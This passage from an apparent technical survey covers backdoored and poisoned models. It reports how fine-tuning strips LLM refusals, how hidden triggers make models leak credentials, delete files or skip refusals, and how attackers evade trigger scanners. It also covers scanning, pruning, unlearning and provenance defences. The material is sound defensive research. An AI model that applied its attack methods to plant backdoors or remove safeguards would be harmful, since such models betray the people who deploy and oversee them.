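| Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (about 15,000 general instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% → 18.8% | not tested |

Fine-tuning on thousands of harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model may forget its safety training, or it may learn from so many helpful answers to comply with every request. Far fewer examples are enough when they directly oppose refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%.

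A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made Llama-2 lose more of its refusals. In several earlier experiments, a higher learning rate also removed more of the backdoors, so an owner who raises it to clean a model may remove more of the model's refusals too.

Mixing 500 examples of refusals into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, so adding more did not close the gap.

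*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes an explanation for why training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, can weaken refusals. The task's gradients start nearly at right angles to the weight changes that would weaken refusals, but the curvature of the loss surface gradually bends training towards those changes. The first-order rule from the section on full fine-tuning leaves out this curvature, so it predicts almost no damage. Under this theory, damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling a short run would multiply the minimum predicted damage by 16.

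### LoRA, and doubts about the measurements

LoRA does not reliably preserve refusals either. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful-answer rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. *SaLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA and its variants weakened safety even when the training data were harmless, while a version that restricts the adapter kept the harmful rate close to its original level. The owner can at least recover the original model by detaching the LoRA adapter, whereas recovering it after full fine-tuning requires a saved copy.

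*The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) concludes the opposite, describing PEFT as mandatory for preserving safety training. Its evidence is that a Qwen2.5 model with under a billion parameters scored 0.00% on arithmetic word problems after full fine-tuning on another mathematics dataset. That is a striking loss of ability, but an arithmetic score doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the best reason to doubt the size of the problem. The researchers used LoRA to train four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless datasets, mostly of 8,000 to 15,000 examples, and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data. On the four tasks with checkable answers, safety usually got worse during the first two passes and then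 recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they started, the 4-billion-parameter model became safer, and only the smallest ended up less safe on average.

Qi and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, within the period when Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the most damage. This may explain part of the disagreement, though the models and training methods also differed. A model trained until its accuracy on the task stops improving might lose less safety than the 2023 figures suggest.

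Some of the reported damage is also a measurement error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a model that labels answers safe or unsafe, marked many of those replies unsafe. This objection is weaker against the 2023 study, whose fine-tuned models still wrote fluent, detailed answers. In their own tests for *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that purely harmless examples can compromise a chat model's safety. The effect is real, but its size depends a good deal on the model, the length of training and how the answers are judged.

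### Freezing the layers that carry refusals

If refusals depended on a few layers, an owner could freeze those and train the rest. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, report that a few consecutive middle layers are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They compared the model's internal features for pairs of requests and found that the features of harmful and harmless requests began to diverge in those layers. They also scaled the weights of different ranges of layers and measured how often the model refused innocent questions that sounded dangerous. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, they identified layers 6 to 12 as the crucial ones. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning did, with similar performance on the new task.

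Later papers disagree about whether safety is consistently located in these layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also finds refusals concentrated in the middle of the network. But in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), Li, Su and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the search for the layers on the same four models. They also tested methods that pick out individual weights or neurons, running each method on ten sets of harmful requests. If safety had a fixed location, all ten runs would pick out the same components. In most settings, the components found in all ten runs made up only 28% to 72% of those found in any run. After the researchers removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests, the share for neurons fell to between 14% and 19%.

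Freezing more weights can still help when it isn't known exactly which ones matter. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and measured its harmfulness under four kinds of attack (lower is better). The average score was 53.84 with nothing frozen, 33.95 with the most safety-relevant 10% of weights frozen, 21.44 with 30% and 18.43 with 50%.

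Kim and colleagues argue that safety is spread over combinations of weights, so freezing individual weights misses much of it. Their method collects a layer's inputs while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, and finds the main directions U along which those inputs vary. It then rewrites the layer's weights W as WU, in which each number combines a whole row of W. Freezing the 10% of these numbers that matter most for refusals reduced the score to 14.67, which is lower than the score from freezing half of the original weights.

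Freezing protects much less against harmful training data. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found the depth at which restoring the original features brought refusals back, and froze every layer up to that point. The original models refused at least 91% of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples, the partly frozen models refused at most 4%, because the remaining layers had learned to comply. Freezing the layer ranges that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for their four models worked no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

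An honest owner is more likely to have a few harmful examples in the data by accident, and freezing did help in that case. When 5% of 100 training examples were harmful, a partly frozen Llama model learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Checking the training data therefore matters at least as much as choosing which layers to freeze. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) removes the examples that degrade safety instead of freezing layers, on the grounds that freezing limits what the model can learn.

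### The same freeze protects good and bad properties

The first-order rule for backdoors also applies to refusals if the loss on examples of correct refusals replaces the backdoor loss. Freezing a weight removes its term from both sums, and the calculation is the same whether the owner wants the property or an attacker planted it.

The gentler methods can also preserve a backdoor. A penalty for departing from the base model's features protects whatever those features do, including any response to a trigger. Replay preserved both the film-review skill and the backdoor in Cui and colleagues' experiment. An owner could try to protect only refusals, as Kim and colleagues do, but a backdoor that uses the same weights would also gain some protection.

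Which effect matters more therefore depends on how far the owner trusts the base model. If the owner has good reason to trust how the publisher trained and distributed it, the more likely harm is that retraining will reduce the model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, its resistance to attacks or its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Freezing most of the layers limits all three losses. If the model's origin is doubtful, preserving everything it learned may be worse than losing some of it. The owner can measure the losses by testing the model before and after training, and can repair some of them with more data, but such tests don't reveal a backdoor that survives.

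A base model can test well and still be untrustworthy. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when three chosen words followed them. The model gave worst-scoring answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the words added. Freezing a base like this to keep its refusals would also keep the exception.

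## Repairing or replacing the inherited weights

Besides freezing a base model or fine-tuning it on clean data, an owner can search it for a backdoor, train it in a way meant to disable backdoors, or replace the inherited weights. These options require data or computing power, or reduce accuracy. Many of the best results come from tests in which the attacker did not expect the defence.

### Searching a language model for its trigger

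An owner who knows the trigger can usually repair the model easily by adding the trigger to ordinary training examples, keeping the correct answers, and fine-tuning on the result. Unlike clean fine-tuning, this trains the model on triggered inputs. Finding the trigger is hard, because a modern language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a trigger can combine several of them.

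*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft team's scanner for backdoored models. The scanner requires the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training and no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

1. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model makes up the user's message itself. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
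2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique from the study of DNA sequences, and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the answers sharply, the scanner flags the model.

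The score in step 3 is an average over the questions of

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights, and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. It is low when the tokens of the question draw little on the candidate, as happens when the model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the model is nearly certain what to output next. The third term is

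L_div = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log p(b_t)

where b_1 to b_S are the tokens of the model's normal answer, p is their probability once the candidate is in the prompt, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose V is 32,000. If each normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, L_div is about −0.07. If a real trigger cuts those probabilities to 0.001, it falls to about −0.67.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves through full fine-tuning, LoRA or QLoRA. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose trigger produced insecure code. One of those five detections came from a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

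The scanner raised no alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in six would still pass all 13 about 9% of the time. With a false-positive rate that high, false alarms would far outnumber real detections on a public hub where few models are backdoored.

When the scanner missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, either step 2 had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or step 3 had ranked it below the top ten. But an approximate trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model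 not to respond to approximate triggers.

Microsoft also notes that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, that it may miss triggers a publisher inserts to identify its own model, and that the team has not tried it on models that also take images. The scanner finds backdoors but does not remove them. Because it relies on memorised examples, it may also miss the Lazarus attack, which involves no poisoned training run, so there may be no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

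Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 texts sampled from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test checked the scanner's premise with a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do somewhat better. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and only needs to find the circumstances that trigger it, such as "the year is 2028". Even with this advantage, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

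A newer approach examines the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the entire vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. It still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker had frozen the early layers that the statistic uses, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data to hide the backdoor. But attackers who penalised the statistic during training pushed the trigger off the top of the overall ranking. Both models had under 400 million parameters, so it isn't clear whether the signal is as strong in the larger models people mostly download.

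### Removing suspicious neurons

The confidence-based detector for PEFT screens inputs but leaves the backdoor in the weights, whereas repair methods try to remove it. Fine-Pruning, an early repair method, prunes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. It takes little computing power, but it fails when the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, as it did against the latent backdoor in the face model.

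Later pruning methods choose neurons differently. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes those whose effect on the output is most sensitive to small changes in their weights. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested ANP on CIFAR-10 classifiers in 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. In 18 of them, ANP reduced attack success to 12% or less, with an average of about 3%. In the other, the backdoor still worked 98% of the time. Clean accuracy was 92%, so the owner could not have detected the failure by testing the model on clean data.

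One pruning rule, which needs no data, removes the channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature across the image) whose weights could amplify a change in the input the most. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to inherited image encoders at a hundred thresholds, and attack success and clean accuracy fell almost together at every one. The channels that reacted to the trigger tended to be the ones the rule picks out in a classifier trained from scratch on poisoned data, but not in a base model that an attacker had poisoned directly. A rule for finding bad neurons can therefore work well on the backdoors it was designed for and still fail on an inherited one.

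*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) repairs malware classifiers in which a backdoor lets marked malware pass as harmless. It uses clean data to find neurons whose activity looks abnormal, then fine-tunes the model with the gradient reversed for those neurons, which pushes them away from what they had learned. With 1% of the training data, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to almost zero. But someone who downloads a model often has none of its training data, and it is unclear how well the method would work with substitute data.

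### Forcing the head away from its old solution

Min and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning repaired a backdoored classifier depended on the share of training images the attacker had poisoned. Training only the head on clean images reduced attack success to below 5% at high poisoning rates, generally 10% or more, but had no effect at low rates.

Whether replacing the head removes the backdoor depends on the features of triggered images. When an attacker poisons many images, the network learns to represent triggered images as a separate group, and a retrained head can give that group its correct labels. When the attacker poisons only a few, the features of triggered images are mixed in with those of the target class, so replacing the head removes nothing and the repair has to move the features. A careful attacker would presumably poison few images to avoid notice.

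The table shows averages over eight tests on CIFAR-10, with four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Repair on clean images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Train the head | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Train every layer | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset the head, train every layer | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Reset the head, freeze it, train the features | 91.8% | 15.1% |

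The method in the last row reverses the usual arrangement by freezing a head with random weights and training the features to fit it. The resulting change in the features breaks most of the backdoors, but accuracy drops by nearly three points.

*Feature-shift tuning* (FST) aims for the same movement without a random head. The owner resets the head to random weights w and trains every layer to minimise

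L_task + α · (w · w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

where w_old is the original head and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product w · w_old is large when the new head resembles the old one. If w_old is (3, 4), a new head equal to it has an inner product of 25, one at right angles such as (4, −3) has 0, and the opposite head (−3, −4) has −25. The condition on the length stops training from lowering the penalty simply by making w enormous.

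Suppose the trigger changes the features in a way that raised the target's score by 8 under the old head. Under the opposite head, the same change lowers the score by 8. Training moves the features of ordinary images until they suit the new head, but the clean data contain no triggered images, so nothing makes the trigger's effect change with them. This is a simplification, because in a real network the trigger's effect also changes, though evidently not enough to restore the backdoor.

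On CIFAR-10, FST cut average attack success over the 19 tests from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. It needed 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images, and ten passes through them. Min and colleagues report consistent results with as few as 50 images. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell to 0.2%, but accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 79.7%, which is a considerable loss for a model that may be clean.

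FST is designed to cause what Kumar and colleagues called feature distortion, which they found made models less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Min and colleagues measured accuracy on familiar inputs, so the full loss of accuracy may be larger than they reported. FST also needs an old head for the same classes, which a downstream owner has usually thrown away. The owner could first train a head on the frozen base and then use FST to move away from it. This seems reasonable for a latent backdoor, since the new head would learn the link between the trigger's features and the target class, but Min and colleagues started all their tests with a finished classifier.

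One of the 19 tests used an attack designed to mix the features of triggered and clean images, and FST reduced its success rate to 1.4%. This is good evidence that FST works against one kind of prepared attacker. An attacker who simulated FST itself while preparing the attack, as FAB's designers did with ordinary fine-tuning, would be a harder test.

### Keeping only the weights the new task uses

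A base model contains much that a narrow task doesn't need, and some of its faults may be there. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore choose which individual weights a new model inherits. The owner runs the new task's examples through the base model and records which neurons they activate. The new model inherits the weights that matter for these examples, called the relevant slice. The owner then reinitializes the other weights and fine-tunes the whole network. The method needs no data beyond what the owner would already use for fine-tuning.

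The researchers measure the benefit with a *defect inheritance rate*, the share of the base model's known defects (adversarial examples or backdoor triggers) that also appear in the downstream model. If 100 altered images fool the base model and 44 of them also fool the model built on it, the rate is 44%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ReMoS reduced inherited defects by 63% to 86% on image tasks and 40% to 61% on language tasks, and Zhang, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 3%.

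*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) compares ReMoS with a more aggressive method called SEAM. On one network, the defect inheritance rate was 44% with ordinary fine-tuning, 20% with ReMoS and 12% with SEAM. ReMoS discarded only 10% of the weights in one network and 3% in another, which suggests that its criterion for irrelevant weights is conservative.

These are large improvements for an owner worried about ordinary defects, but 12% to 20% is a lot of surviving defects if each one is a way to get past a face scanner. Slicing would also miss a well-made latent backdoor. It discards weights that the new task doesn't use, but such a backdoor works through the same features as genuine examples of the target class. The task uses the weights behind those features, so the slice would keep them.

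### When the owner's own data are suspect too

Most repairs assume that the owner has some data known to be clean. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues drop this assumption with T-Core, which they built for someone who distrusts both the encoder and the training images and has too little memory to train the whole network. They argue that it is easier to identify a few things that are surely clean than to find everything that is poisoned. T-Core starts from those few and works outwards:

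1. It trains a head on the frozen encoder and looks at how each class's images group together at several layers. It keeps images that are always in the largest group and always have the same neighbours, and picks the most consistent 1% of each class.
2. It trains a head on the rest of the data and, at the same time, on the trusted images with deliberately wrong labels. This ruins the head's performance on clean images but much less on poisoned ones, so the images with the highest loss are almost certainly clean. T-Core adds them until it trusts about a fifth of the data.
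3. It disturbs the encoder's normalisation settings until accuracy drops, then finds which channels best restore accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the others to random weights.
4. It trains the reset channels and a new head on the trusted images, gradually adding more, and stops at 90% of the data.

The first step picked only clean images in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate. The complete method brought attack success below 10% whether the attacker had poisoned the encoder, the data, or both with the same trigger. On a traffic-sign classifier, attack success fell from 99.6% to 3.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 80.8% to 90.9% because the reset channels had learned the new task. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took under 20 minutes and used about 5 gigabytes of graphics memory.

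T-Core does badly when data are scarce. In one test on just 5,000 images, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.2%. The tests covered only images, and step 1 assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows how step 1 works and designs the trigger to match the images it would select. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels of 255, the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time after T-Core. The success rate rose to 13.4% at 8 levels, 21.5% at 12, and 92.5% at 16. They describe this as resilience to moderate changes, but a change of 16 levels is still fairly faint, and few automated systems have anyone looking at the images.

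The stopping point in step 4 may be a bigger practical problem. Against one common attack, the attack success rate was 5.9% when stopping at 90% of the data and 79.4% when continuing to 95%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning this setting for each kind of poisoning, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they have little to guide the tuning.

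### Planting a backdoor in an agent and unlearning it

Classifier repairs don't carry over easily to language-model agents, which have no short list of classes. For agents, the owner can use the method from the section on full fine-tuning, which plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to unlearn it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. This method needs no clean copy of the model and no knowledge of the original trigger.

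Huang, Puri and colleagues, in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Triggers included the user's location, internet address and language, and the hostile actions included deleting files and transferring money. Planting the second backdoor erased only about half of the original backdoors. In some of the others, the original trigger unexpectedly began to set off the new backdoor's action. This is a good reason not to stop after planting the second backdoor, because the new actions in the experiments were harmful too.

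The unlearning step had two versions. The first trained the model to ignore the known trigger and continue the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. The second trained the model to report the trigger and then refuse the hostile action, which worked in 14 of 18 runs. Training the model to ignore the trigger seems the better choice, though the samples are small.

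The original backdoor never survived the planting step intact when the new backdoor had the same type of trigger, such as a location. An owner doesn't know the original trigger's type, so they can't use this directly, but they could perhaps plant several backdoors with different types of trigger, one after another.

An attacker might install several backdoors for redundancy. In models with two to four backdoors, planting and then unlearning an unrelated one cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also tested unlearning one of the original backdoors directly, assuming the owner already knew its trigger, and this cleared 52 of the 60 others. The paper's abstract reports the second result, but the first is more relevant to most owners, who wouldn't know any of the triggers. Twenty-one cases are too few to establish which approach works better.

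Even after a successful repair, the model may still detect the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model with a method that estimates which words each layer's features favour. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the top ten at some intermediate layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) supports the idea that detecting a trigger is separate from acting on it. In the backdoored models it examines, many internal features reliably activated when the trigger appeared, but switching them off rarely stopped the backdoor behaviour.

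No one knows whether leftover recognition is dangerous. Later training might reconnect it to a hostile action more easily than it could build a backdoor from nothing, which would matter to anyone who passes on the repaired model. All the evidence on this method comes from one model and one test environment, and the attackers did not design their backdoors to last. P-Trojan or the refined backdoors of Zhan and colleagues would be a harder test.

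### Training from scratch on data that may be poisoned

Training from random weights removes every fault stored in the inherited weights, in any layer, including faults no one could have found. It doesn't remove an architectural backdoor or malicious model code. For image classifiers, Renofeation recovers much of the accuracy lost by training from random weights. The computing cost alone prevents almost everyone from training a large language model from scratch.

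Training from scratch also shifts the owner's trust from the old weights to the new training data. A language model needs far more text than anyone can read, so most of it comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same held for poisoning during fine-tuning.

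When an attack needs a fixed number of pages rather than a fixed share of the data, a larger dataset gives no extra protection. An attacker can poison 20 times as much text without writing more pages, and has more places to hide them. The backdoor in these pre-training experiments made the model output gibberish, which is simple to learn and easy to notice, so a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

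Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. The command-running backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived three rounds of it. An owner who trains from scratch therefore has to control where the data come from, and a small curated dataset may be safer than a large scraped one, though it produces a weaker model.

### Distilling the suspect model into a new one

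Distillation replaces the suspect model using less compute than repeating the pre-training. The owner trains a new model to reproduce the suspect model's outputs or features on clean inputs. The new model learns the useful skills but is never trained on a triggered input, so it should have no way to learn the backdoor.

Distilling an image encoder into a new one that starts from random weights mostly works as a defence against backdoors. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this, attack success fell from over 80% to below 15% on most tasks, although clean accuracy often fell by ten points or more. The exception was a classifier of house numbers, on which one attack succeeded 92.7% of the time before distillation. It still succeeded 57.7% of the time when the owner distilled on images like those the encoder was trained on, and 50.1% when they used house numbers. The researchers suggest that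 photographs of house numbers contain noisy features, such as stray digits at the edges, that carry the backdoor into the new encoder.

Distillation gives contamination another route into language models, because it often means training on text the suspect model wrote. Huang and colleagues point out that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a source model's observations while it was producing examples, and that the model trained on those examples learned to leak data.

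Training on harmless-looking text can also pass on a trait from the model that wrote it, if both models started from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything else. After training on those sequences, a copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the model being trained came from a different base.

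A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start at weights θ₀, and let the suspect model have since moved a small distance δ, so that its weights are θ₀ + δ. The new model still has weights θ₀ and learns to match the suspect's output f on some input. If g is the gradient of f with respect to the weights, the two outputs differ by about g · δ. With squared error, one training step moves the new model by

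η (g · δ) g

and the inner product of this movement with δ is

η (g · δ)²

A square is never negative, so for any input, the step moves the new model either partly towards the suspect or at right angles to that direction. For example, if δ = (0.3, −0.1) and g = (1, 2), then g · δ = 0.1, the movement is η × (0.1, 0.2), and its inner product with δ is 0.01η. Different inputs have gradients in different directions, so training on many inputs pulls the new model towards the suspect in all the directions their gradients cover. If the new model starts from unrelated weights, δ is no longer small and the argument fails.

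The owl experiment involved a general preference rather than a trigger, so it doesn't prove that a backdoor would transfer in the same way. The calculation suggests that a backdoor wouldn't transfer if it depends only on weights that ordinary inputs never use, because g is zero for those weights and the new model's copies of them don't change. But many backdoors share weights with the ordinary task, and for those, starting both models from the same weights is an avoidable risk.

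If the suspect model is a fine-tune of a well-known open model, distilling it into the clean original is risky because the two share a starting point, a condition Cloud and colleagues warn about. Distilling it into a new model from an unrelated base is safer, even though the original has the right size and vocabulary. If the owner has enough data for the task, they can fine-tune the clean original on that data and avoid the suspect model's outputs.

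## How to choose between freezing and retraining in a given case

An owner choosing between freezing and retraining has to weigh a small chance of a serious attack against a certain loss of accuracy or a certain computing bill. One way to compare them is to estimate the expected cost of each option:

expected cost = p × s × L + c

- p is the chance that the base is compromised.
- s is the chance that the fault is live under that option, meaning that it works in the finished model.
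- L is the loss if somebody uses the fault.
- c is what the option itself costs in accuracy, safety and computing, whether or not the base has a fault.

For a given base, p is the same whichever option the owner picks. Freezing or retraining changes only s and c.

### A worked case

As an illustration, let one unit be a thousand dollars and L = 1,000, so an attack would cost a million dollars. The owner measures c relative to freezing.

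| Option | s | c | Expected cost | Cost at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the base | 1 | 0 | 1,000p | 20 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | 8 | 300p + 8 | 14 |
| Training from scratch | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

At p = 2%, full fine-tuning is the cheapest. Freezing and fine-tuning cost the same when 700p = 8, or p is about 1.1%. Below that, freezing is cheaper because fine-tuning would cost 8 units to avoid a smaller expected loss. Training from scratch becomes the cheapest only when 300p + 8 is more than 60, or p is above about 17%.

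For fine-tuning, s matters as much as p. At p = 2%, fine-tuning costs 20s + 8, so it costs less than freezing only if s is below 0.6. Measured persistence after full fine-tuning ranges from almost nothing to 100%, so an owner who doesn't know the attack can't be sure whether s is below 0.6.

The value of c can also be negative. With plenty of data, full fine-tuning often produces a more accurate model than freezing the base, so it may be the better choice even if p is zero. With little data, c could be well above 8.

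Estimating p is the hardest part. Düzgün's scan found about 1.5 malicious repositories per million on Hugging Face, but none had tampered weights, so the count is almost no help in estimating how common undetected backdoors in weights are. Such backdoors are cheap to make. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials.

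### Attackers who expect retraining

If the attacker designed the backdoor to persist, s can be 1 under full fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning then costs 1,000p + 8, which is always 8 more than freezing, so the choice is between freezing and training from scratch. Training from scratch costs less when p is above 6%.

If fine-tuning activates the fault, freezing is the better choice, the reverse of the first case. Freezing has s = 0 and costs nothing, while fine-tuning costs 1,000p + 8. This assumes that nothing else, such as compression, activates the fault.

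An owner rarely knows which kind of attacker to expect, so s has to be an average over the possibilities. Suppose 60% of compromised base models have an ordinary backdoor, 20% a persistent one and 20% a dormant one.

| Kind of fault | Share | s if frozen | s after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 60% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Persistent backdoor | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Dormant backdoor | 20% | 0 | 1 |
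| Weighted average | | 0.80 | 0.58 |

At p = 2%, freezing now costs 16 and fine-tuning 19.6, so freezing has replaced fine-tuning as the cheapest option even though the chance of compromise is the same. Fine-tuning is now cheapest only when p is between about 3.6% and 9%, compared with 1.1% and 17% in the first case. If dormant backdoors were more than 0.7 times as common as ordinary ones, fine-tuning would make a live fault more likely.

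These shares are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. But the calculation suggests that full fine-tuning protects less than tests against ordinary backdoors imply, and that an owner who chooses it should have another reason as well, such as better accuracy.

If a base may have several faults, the owner should add up p × s × L for each. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the base in the first case also contains a data trap, and that a leak of the owner's records would cost 3,000. If full fine-tuning sets off the trap and freezing disables it, fine-tuning's expected cost rises by 30, from 14 to 44. Freezing still costs 20, so it becomes the better choice.

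### Who can supply weights, data or inputs

Here, the *attack surface* of a downstream model means all the routes by which people outside the owner's control can supply its weights, training data or inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2 E2025), by whether they control the model's parameters, the training data, the inputs to the finished model or the source code, or can only send queries.

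Weights can come from the publisher, adapter developers and anyone who has since altered the model or its stored file. Model code usually comes the same way. The hub that hosts the model is another point of entry. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that its unreleased models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities.

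Training data can come from customers, contractors or the open web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Freezing the base doesn't prevent an attack through the training data, because a new head also learns from that data.

Repeated training after release gives attackers more chances to poison a model. NIST's examples of real poisoning include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and mass emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both attacks relied on the model continuing to learn. An owner who plans to retrain every month on whatever users send in should therefore estimate the risk of poisoning for each round.

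Inputs come from users and, if the model is an agent, from the documents and web pages it reads. Most backdoor attacks need this route as well as one of the other two, because somebody has to put the trigger in an input. NIST says that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs.

That is too strict for triggers that can appear without an attacker placing them, such as the blue mug in the robot attack. An owner who accepts inputs only from trusted staff can reasonably use a lower L, but not zero.

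### What hashes and signatures establish

Checking where the base came from can lower p for every option at once, usually for much less than the cost of retraining.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short number computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the hash of the publisher's file, the owner knows that the two files are identical. Comparing hashes would expose an edit to even a few neurons, as in the Lazarus attack, provided that the publisher computed the reference hash before the edit.

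A hash on the download page offers little protection against an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account, because the intruder can replace both the file and the hash. A *digital signature* is harder to forge because signing the altered file requires the publisher's secret key, which an intruder may not have even with control of the account. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

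NVIDIA records the hash of every model file in a manifest and puts one signature on the full bundle, so the owner verifies the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer files (which control how the model splits text) together. A hash of the weights alone wouldn't reveal a change to a chat template stored in a separate file.

Both checks verify a file only against its source and don't cover changes made before publication, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) points out in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries. If an honest publisher trained on poisoned web text, the backdoored model still gets a valid signature.

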